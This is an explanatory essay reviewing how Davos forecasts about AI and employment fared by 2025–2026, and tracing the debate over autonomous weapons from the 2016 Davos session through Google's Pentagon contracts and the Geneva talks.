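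Fortune (2017), reporting from the following year's meeting, cited both the Oxford figure and a forecast by the research company Forrester of a net loss of only 7% of jobs by 2025.

### Augmentation, retraining and the "useless class"

The most popular answer at Davos was augmentation, or using AI to help workers instead of replacing them. Ginni Rometty, the chief executive of IBM, promoted it at the 2017 session on AI. According to the World Economic Forum, she said that humans "need to remain in control" and that everybody would need retraining. She also spoke of "new collar" jobs, such as cloud computing technician, which require technical skills but not necessarily a university degree.

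Augmentation, a principle for designers and employers, also became a prediction. Fortune (2017), reporting on a panel that week, concluded that general intelligence like the human brain's was still a long way off, and that until then AI would augment people rather than replace them. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had told the panel that such intelligence was "probably six or seven decades" away. If his estimate is much too long, the prediction covers a much shorter period than it seemed to.

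Both of Schwab's effects can occur in one company, as they did at IBM. Rometty's successor, Arvind Krishna, said in 2023 that IBM would pause hiring for back-office jobs that AI could do. In 2025 he told The Wall Street Journal that AI had replaced the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, but that total employment had risen because IBM had hired more programmers and salespeople. Those new jobs did not necessarily go to the people whose work IBM had automated.

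The Forum's solution for workers displaced by technology was retraining. In January 2019 it published *Towards a Reskilling Revolution*, which estimated that retraining the 1.4 million American workers it expected technology to displace over the next decade would cost $34 billion, or about $24,800 each. The paper estimated that companies acting alone could profitably retrain only 25% of them, while the government could retrain 77% and gain more from higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments than it spent. At Davos a year later, the Forum launched the Reskilling Revolution, a programme to provide a billion people with better education, skills and jobs by 2030. Someone who takes an online course and someone who finds a new career both count towards that target, so reaching it wouldn't show how many displaced workers had found a job.

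The 25% figure means that, by the Forum's own calculation, most employers had no financial reason to retrain most of the workers they displaced. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, described the consequences in a New York Times article from Davos in January 2019. In passages quoted in Truthdig's *Executives at Davos Are Eager for Automation*, he writes that executives "wring their hands" about job losses in public, while in private "they are racing to automate their own workforces". Mohit Joshi, president of the technology services company Infosys, told Roose that clients who once wanted to cut their workforce by 5 or 10% were now asking why they couldn't manage with 1% of it.

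Joshi's company sold automation, so he had an interest in making demand sound strong. Private conversations at a conference are also not a representative sample, and some executives were more candid in public than Roose's account suggests. According to Fortune, David Taylor, the head of Procter & Gamble, had warned two years earlier that the problem of displaced workers would only grow if companies didn't take responsibility for it. Still, Roose seems to have been right about the direction. In the Forum's 2025 jobs survey, 40% of employers said openly that they expected to reduce their workforce where AI could automate tasks.

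In his 2020 speech, Harari doubted that retraining would be enough. He agreed that new jobs would appear, but asked how a 50-year-old truck driver who loses his job to a self-driving vehicle could become a software engineer or a yoga teacher. The driver would also have to retrain more than once. Harari expected "a cascade of ever bigger disruptions" because AI was nowhere near its full potential, so the new jobs would change and vanish too. People who couldn't keep up would form a "useless class", by which he meant useless to the economy and the political system, not to their friends and family. He thought this would be worse than exploitation, because exploited workers can at least go on strike.

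### Checking the forecasts for 2020

The pandemic reduced work so much in 2020 that the year's data can't show whether the Forum's forecast of a net loss of five million jobs was right. The International Labour Organization estimated that the working hours lost that year were equivalent to 255 million full-time jobs, 50 times the Forum's figure.

The figures for 2019 are more useful, since four of the five years had passed by then. American employers had added about 11 million jobs since the end of 2014, and unemployment was at its lowest in 50 years. That is consistent with the World Economic Forum's forecast, because the United States was one of only five economies where the Forum expected job gains to exceed losses. Germany and Japan are better tests, because the Forum expected both to lose jobs overall. Between 2015 and 2019, employment rose by more than 2 million in Germany and more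 than 3 million in Japan, a combined gain about as large as the loss the Forum had expected across all 15 economies.

The Forum may have been forecasting only the effect of disruption, and ordinary economic growth may have hidden that effect. If so, no employment figure could have shown the forecast to be wrong.

The companies' prediction about office work was a little more accurate, although they were wrong about the number of jobs lost. Office and administrative employment in the United States stayed at about 21.8 million jobs between 2015 and 2018 while total employment grew, so its share of all jobs fell.

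### Checking the forecasts for 2025

The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) reports another survey, in which 816 executives and experts from the technology sector said when they expected each of 21 changes to happen. Three of the changes concern AI doing people's work. Schwab printed the results in his book, and the publisher's description of the book later presented some of the changes as things "we will see" by 2025.

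| Change expected by 2025 | Share who expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars make up 10% of cars on US roads | 79% | No |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75% | No, unless using an AI tool counts |
| An AI sits on a company's board of directors | 45% | Yes |

The driverless car forecast was too high by a factor of almost ten thousand. Ten percent of American vehicles would be about 28 million, and Waymo, the country's largest operator of driverless taxis, had roughly 3,000 at the end of 2025. Many more cars can steer themselves, but they need a person to supervise.

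The audit forecast is harder to score because the Forum didn't define what it means for AI to perform an audit. Human auditors still sign the reports and take legal responsibility for them, so on a strict reading the forecast didn't come true. Big accounting firms use AI to search documents and flag odd transactions, but when the British audit regulator reviewed the six largest firms in 2025, it found that they weren't formally measuring how these tools affected audit quality. Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how much of the work AI does.

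The AI director was the least expected of the three events, and the only one that happened. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that a system called SKAI was an independent board member with a vote. The fund's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI next to the human directors, and the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* describes its first meeting. SKAI has one of seven votes, and people write its instructions. IT specialists who spoke to Fergana News called it a publicity stunt. According to the same article, a Hong Kong investment company, Deep Knowledge Ventures, gave an algorithm a vote on its investments in May 2014. If that counts, the event happened before the survey asked about it.

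The experts were far too optimistic about how fast people replace equipment. A single willing company can put an AI on its board, but changing 10% of all cars requires millions of people to buy new ones. Forrester's forecast of a 7% net loss of jobs by 2025 was also wrong, as the United States had over 10% more jobs that year than in 2015.

### The Forum's later forecasts

The Forum has repeated its jobs survey every two or three years, and its overall conclusion keeps changing.

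| Edition | Forecast for | Jobs lost | Jobs gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015–2020 | 7.1 million | 2 million | −5.1 million |
| 2018 | 2018–2022 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million |
| 2020 | 2020–2025 | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million |
| 2023 | 2023–2027 | 83 million | 69 million | −14 million |
| 2025 | 2025–2030 | 92 million | 170 million | +78 million |

The editions cover different countries and use different methods, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Each net figure is also a small difference between two large, uncertain estimates, so it can easily change sign.

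The latest edition, from January 2025, draws on forecasts from more than 1,000 employers. They expect AI and information processing to create slightly more jobs than they eliminate (11 million against 9 million), and robots and autonomous systems to cause a net loss of 5 million. In 2016, employers had expected net losses from AI and net gains from robots. The largest single source of growth is about 35 million additional farmworkers, a group the first edition did not cover in its forecasts, so the overall net gain of 78 million jobs does not imply more work for accountants.

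### AI and employment in 2025 and 2026

AI's ability to do paid work has improved very quickly. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video animation, at least as well as a professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. The index leaves out work that involves dealing with clients or colleagues, the kind of work that Arntz and colleagues thought would protect most jobs. Even so, such a large increase in 13 months is much closer to Harari's cascade than to Suleyman's six or seven decades.

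The effect on the whole economy is much smaller. When Schwab's book came out, the IMF (2016) objected in a review that American productivity growth had been slow since 1970, apart from a brief internet boom. Schwab himself put the growth rate at 1.3% a year for 2007 to 2014, compared with 2.8% for 1947 to 1983. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). That is clearly faster than in the years Schwab was writing about, but still below the post-war average. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising faster.

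Workers are also getting a smaller share of what the economy produces. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of America's gross domestic income in that quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which they make up less than half (*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, International Business Times, 2026). Harari would expect this, but it's weak evidence for his view because labour's share was already falling in most rich countries when Schwab wrote his book.

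The most informative study of employment itself is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Brynjolfsson had been vice-chair of the Forum council that ran the 2015 technology survey. The study uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to follow millions of workers from before the release of ChatGPT until July 2025. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall in this way. Young people's employment declined only in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, not in those where they mostly use it to augment their own work.

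Rometty's distinction therefore seems to matter in practice, although her principle didn't stop companies from choosing automation. The result isn't conclusive, because technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, which would also hurt young programmers. The economists tried to rule this out by comparing workers within the same company, but that comparison can't remove every difference between a programmer and a receptionist.

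Evidence from Denmark points the other way. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no effect on pay or hours and could rule out an average change of more than 1%. Both studies use data from before the recent jump in scores on the *Remote Labor Index*, so neither measures the effect of current agents on employment.

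### What would settle the argument with Harari

Schwab, Rometty and Harari all expected AI to destroy some jobs and create others. They disagreed about whether people who lose the old jobs can get the new ones, and whether the new ones will last long enough to be worth training for. Schwab's farming example doesn't settle this, because the move off the land took more than a century and much of it happened when farmers' children chose other work, whereas a 50-year-old driver who loses his job has to find new work within his own career.

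Self-driving trucks have displaced very few drivers so far, but software engineering, the new career Harari imagined for his truck driver, was among the first occupations where AI seems to have reduced hiring. Harari was wrong about which job AI would affect first, but this strengthens his point about retraining, because someone who began retraining as a software engineer in 2020 would have finished just as the entry-level jobs began to disappear.

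The total number of jobs can't show whether Harari or Schwab and Rometty were right, because it can rise while the same people keep losing work. A better measure is what happens to workers after they lose a job, which the US government surveys every two years. In January 2024, about two-thirds of those who had lost a job in the previous three years, after holding it for at least three, were working again. If Harari is right, that share should fall even while the economy grows, and those who find work should soon lose it again. If Schwab and Rometty are right, the share should hold steady and people's pay should recover. But the survey's main figures leave out people who had held their job for less than three years, so they would miss a driver who retrained as a programmer and lost that job after a year.

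## Autonomous weapons: the 2016 debate and what followed

An autonomous weapon can locate, select and attack targets without human intervention. Davos held an hour-long session on the subject, "What If: Robots Go to War?", on 21 January 2016. The World Economic Forum's *What If* (2016) lists the speakers as Stuart Russell, who had discussed the control of AI on another panel the day before; Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief until 2015; Sir Roger Carr, chairman of the British arms manufacturer BAE Systems; and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England.

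The Christian Science Monitor's *Saving humanity from killer robots starts today, say scientists* wrongly called this the first time the annual meeting had considered the subject. On 22 January 2015 Russell had shared a panel, the World Economic Forum's *A Brave New World?* (2015), with Kenneth Roth, the head of Human Rights Watch. *Artificial intelligence future wows Davos elite* (Carter, 2015) reports that Roth asked how a machine could tell whether a child stumbling towards the front line was lost or a suicide bomber. Russell said such weapons would leave a human soldier with a life expectancy of "about 10 seconds" on the battlefield.

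In a poll at the 2016 session, 88% of people in the room and 55% of those outside said that if they were attacked, they would want autonomous weapons to defend them rather than human "sons and daughters". The panelists thought this was naive. Winfield said it showed "misplaced and misguided confidence in AI systems", because even a well-designed robot makes mistakes in a chaotic environment. The fullest account is in *Experts on killer robots at Davos*, by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, which misdates the session to 2015.

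The question was loaded, since hardly anyone wants to send their children to war. In December 2018, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about using autonomous weapons at all, and 61% were opposed while 22% were in favour (Human Rights Watch, 2019). The Campaign paid for that survey. The two results are compatible, because someone can want robots to protect their own family and still wish that nobody had them, which is roughly how an arms race starts.

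### A million rifles and a million robots

Before the session, Russell set out his case in an article for the Forum's website. *Robots in war* (Russell, 2016) begins with three existing technologies. A self-driving car navigates and recognises objects. A chess program selects its moves and which enemy pieces to capture. An armed drone can launch a missile, but a human pilot chooses the target. If the chess program replaces the pilot and is combined with the car's vision system, the result is an autonomous weapon.

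He pointed to two projects at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as signs of where autonomous weapons were heading. One was developing tiny rotorcraft that could fly fast inside buildings without help. The other planned teams of aircraft that could carry out every step of a strike when jamming cut them off from their commander.

Russell accepted that war is a harder problem for AI than chess, where both players can see the whole board and there are no civilians. He thought that locating and killing people was relatively simple for a machine, but that obeying the laws of war was much harder and probably beyond the AI of the time. This is a concern because it means that an autonomous weapon that cannot obey those laws is easier to build than one that can.

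Russell's main argument is that autonomous weapons are scalable, meaning that their impact grows simply by adding more of them. A million Kalashnikov rifles can kill a huge number of people, but only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need more or less a whole country to support them. A million autonomous weapons need only a few people to acquire and program them. Russell concludes that they would be weapons of mass destruction and would shift power from states to terrorists and criminals. He adds that the weapons would suit repression, because nobody can bribe them or beg them for mercy.

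This argument holds even if robots are better than soldiers at obeying orders or identifying targets, so it is hard to answer by improving the technology. But it depends on who could acquire the weapons. At an assumed $500 each, a million armed drones would cost half a billion dollars, not counting storage, charging or launch. Few terrorist groups could manage that, while most governments could. A group with a thousand drones could still do terrible damage, but the first to benefit from a million would probably be states, including the repressive ones Russell worried about.

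Russell also thought these weapons would make war harder to control. When two autonomous forces fight, a predictable one loses, so both must adapt quickly, and then their own makers can't be sure what they will do. A software update or a successful hack could change the balance of power overnight. He mentioned the fear of a military version of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading helped wipe out almost a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. Most of that value came back within the hour, but the destruction from a war could not be reversed so quickly.

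On stage Russell went further. According to The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, he described a swarm of tens of millions of armed hexacopters sent to kill, for example, every man of a certain age in a city. He said a programme funded like the Manhattan Project could develop it in 18 to 24 months. Carr called this vision "extreme". The prediction was extreme, but it depended on a level of funding that no government is known to have provided, so the timeline can't be checked.

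### Would robots kill fewer civilians?

In his article, Russell responds to Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who was not on the panel. Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths. He says that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, which robots don't feel, and that a robot can risk holding its fire because losing a robot matters less than losing a person. At Davos, Carr objected to this same lack of feeling, complaining that such weapons would have "no emotion or sense of mercy".

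Russell first replies that Arkin assumes robots would fight in exactly the same situations as soldiers do now. He compares this to assuming that armies would use cruise missiles only where they once used spears. The reply is strong because if robots halved civilian deaths per attack, but attacks became three times as common because no soldiers were at risk, total civilian deaths would rise by 50%.

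The second reply concerns who would use the weapons. Arkin's case assumes that well-trained soldiers from law-abiding countries follow the rules of war so badly that robots would do better. Russell says it is inconsistent to believe this and also trust dictators and terrorists never to turn down the robots' "humanitarian setting". He is right about the total number of deaths, but Arkin could answer that terrorists will also ignore a ban, so a ban might remove only the robots that follow the rules of war.

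Arkin and Russell were closer on policy than this suggests. Arkin told The Christian Science Monitor in 2015 that it made sense to hold off deploying the weapons until researchers could show that the weapons behaved better than humans. Arkin would then consider them ready to use, but Russell would still consider a million reliable robots a weapon of mass destruction.

### Carr's umbilical cord

Carr agreed with the scientists more than one might expect from an arms manufacturer. He said that removing the human was "fundamentally wrong", and asked for an "umbilical cord" between person and machine. *Stop killer robots before it is too late, scientists tell Davos forum* (Sailhan, 2016) reports that he wanted a person to decide when to deploy the weapon and to be able to stop it if it malfunctions. But he also said that BAE builds what governments specify, so his objection would not necessarily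 keep the company from building such a weapon if the Ministry of Defence ordered one.

He said 40 countries were working on autonomous weapons. The Campaign reported that he described a potential market of $20 billion, while The Christian Science Monitor gave the figure as $40 billion. The Campaign listed only six countries, and much of the difference between the two country counts may be due to what counts as autonomous.

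Carr distinguished a machine under human control from one that decides for itself "who to fight, how to fight and where to fight". The article in The Conversation makes finer distinctions, separating control over each shot from control over the rules for choosing targets, and describing several degrees of control over each shot.

| Person's role in firing | Example | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
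| Remote control | Armed drone | Chooses the target and fires |
| In the loop | Patriot, an anti-missile system | Presses a button to confirm the target that the system has selected |
| On the loop | Phalanx, a gun that protects ships from missiles | Can abort, but the gun fires if nobody does |
| Off the loop | Landmine | Nothing, after laying the mine |

On this reading, Carr objected to machines that write their own targeting rules, and the article proposes banning those. That ban would be sensible, but it would not cover Russell's swarm, because a person would write the swarm's targeting rule. The article answers that using such a swarm on civilians is already a war crime. Using plague as a weapon is also a war crime, but countries still banned possessing biological weapons as well as using them, because a trial can only happen after the attack.

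The link Carr described between weapon and operator can also break. The Conversation asked what Taranis, BAE's experimental stealth aircraft, would do if it lost its satellite link. It might circle until the signal returned, or fly home. But an enemy can defeat that kind of aircraft by jamming the signal, so armies have a strong reason to build one that continues its mission without it.

### Google and the call to "demilitarize AI"

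Two years later, the World Economic Forum reported Sundar Pichai's view that "Countries need to demilitarize AI", which he called a common goal. His company, Google, was then helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project that April and dozens resigned in May.

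Google let the contract lapse, and in June 2018 Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) adds that he promised to keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. It's not clear that the principles would have excluded Maven itself, because software that finds a truck in a video is not a weapon, even if somebody later fires a missile at the truck.

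Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, along with the promise on surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Fortune, 2025). In the new principles, Google instead promises "appropriate human oversight" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025).

That July, Google and three competitors signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Biddle (2026) obtained the paperwork through a lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

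In April 2026 Google went further and let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), the Pentagon may use the AI for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree that it "should not be used for" autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the reported terms give Google no right to veto the government's operational decisions, and require it to help adjust its safety filters on request.

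Google thus replaced a promise about what it would build with a statement of how its customer should behave. More than 600 employees had urged Pichai to refuse. Their letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), warned that harmful uses could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The warning fairly describes what can happen when a company sells software for a secret network. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that a DeepMind engineer, Sofia Liguori, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel.

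Google says it sells ordinary commercial models on standard terms and still opposes autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight. Refusing would also have had consequences. When Anthropic wouldn't lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI and xAI signed their own deals during that dispute, so the Pentagon still had other suppliers.

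Harari had described the same trap among countries, rather than companies, in his 2020 speech at Davos. Almost every government, he said, will insist that it is one of the good guys and doesn't want killer robots, but that it can't trust its rivals, so it must build them first. "Democracies should lead" is a politer version of the same reasoning. No single company or country can fix this by following its own conscience, so Pichai was right in 2018 that countries had to act together.

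### Ten years of talks in Geneva

Countries were already discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Kane told the 2016 session that progress in those talks was "glacial" and urged the United States to take the lead. She feared that it might already be too late, because many diplomats didn't understand the technology. According to the Campaign, all four panelists wanted a binding treaty. Schwab's book had also called for binding rules on military technology.

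Russell told the session that "strategic arguments will win the day", rather than moral ones. He said the United States had given up biological weapons for strategic reasons, because almost anybody might one day use them. He also said the next 18 months to two years would be critical.

Some progress followed in December 2016, when the convention's members agreed to replace their informal meetings with a formal group of experts, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Moving forward in 2016*. Russia had been the only country to reject the change outright, but it gave way. The number of countries calling for a ban rose from nine to 19 that year. China suggested that the world might need a new binding agreement, and cited the 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before any army had used them.

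Ten years later, on 21 November 2026, the members agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument within two years. They chose that verb because some countries had objected to "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The members did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

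The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Three weeks earlier, 163 countries had backed a resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN in New York, where a majority is enough, but a majority can't pass anything in Geneva. Some observers now want to negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in the 1990s. They got a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and five countries that border Russia have recently left it.

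A treaty would also have to deal with verifying compliance, which Russell listed among the hardest problems. A drone that needs a pilot and one that doesn't can be the same machine with different software, so inspectors couldn't simply count autonomous weapons as they count missiles. Russell also said that a software update can change the military balance overnight.

### On the battlefield

There is some evidence, most of it thin, that armies have already used autonomous weapons. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone the year before, and that it could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that the drone had killed anyone while operating that way. In November 2026 Farge wrote of growing alarm about autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots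 agree to more talks* (2026) is more cautious, citing activists who say that drones that strike independently have appeared in a few cases but haven't been widely rolled out.

Ukraine's drones are close to what Russell described. The country made well over a million small drones in 2024, so the hardware already exists at scale, but most of them need a pilot. Jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone, so some drones now carry software that follows a target for the last few hundred metres after the pilot has chosen it. Others trail a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. Most of these drones are still on the Kalashnikov side of Russell's comparison because they need a pilot, and armies have strong reasons to want to do without one.

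*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November on a new headquarters for the military's drones, which should begin work by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", though unmanned systems aren't necessarily autonomous. A new unified command needs approval from Congress. The project is named after Agincourt, where English longbows beat French armour in 1415. The name is a strange choice, because longbowmen needed years of practice, while the attraction of an autonomous drone is that it needs no operator.

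Russell was therefore right that the parts existed, that numbers would matter and that the technology would move faster than the diplomacy. He hoped powerful countries would accept the strategic argument and give up a cheap, scalable weapon for fear that others would get it, but so far the most powerful one is organising to buy it in bulk. Nobody has used a swarm for mass killing, no war is known to have started through an accident between machines, and states, rather than terrorists, are leading the way. Kane was too gloomy if she meant that no rules were possible, but it looks too late for a ban like the one on blinding lasers, which came before the weapon.

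Nearly everyone, including Google and the Pentagon, now says they want human control, but they still disagree about what it means. A 2012 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgement" but let senior officials approve, after a review, weapons that select human targets. Russell's article cites the directive, which he took to prohibit such weapons. The word "appropriate" also appears in Google's 2025 principles and its 2026 contract, and has no fixed meaning in either.

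Even a person in the loop may have little control. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often took about 20 seconds to approve a target. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts had to check each target independently. Lavender doesn't fire anything, so it falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. A 20-second check would comply with the rules from Geneva if they require a human decision without specifying how much time or information the human must have.
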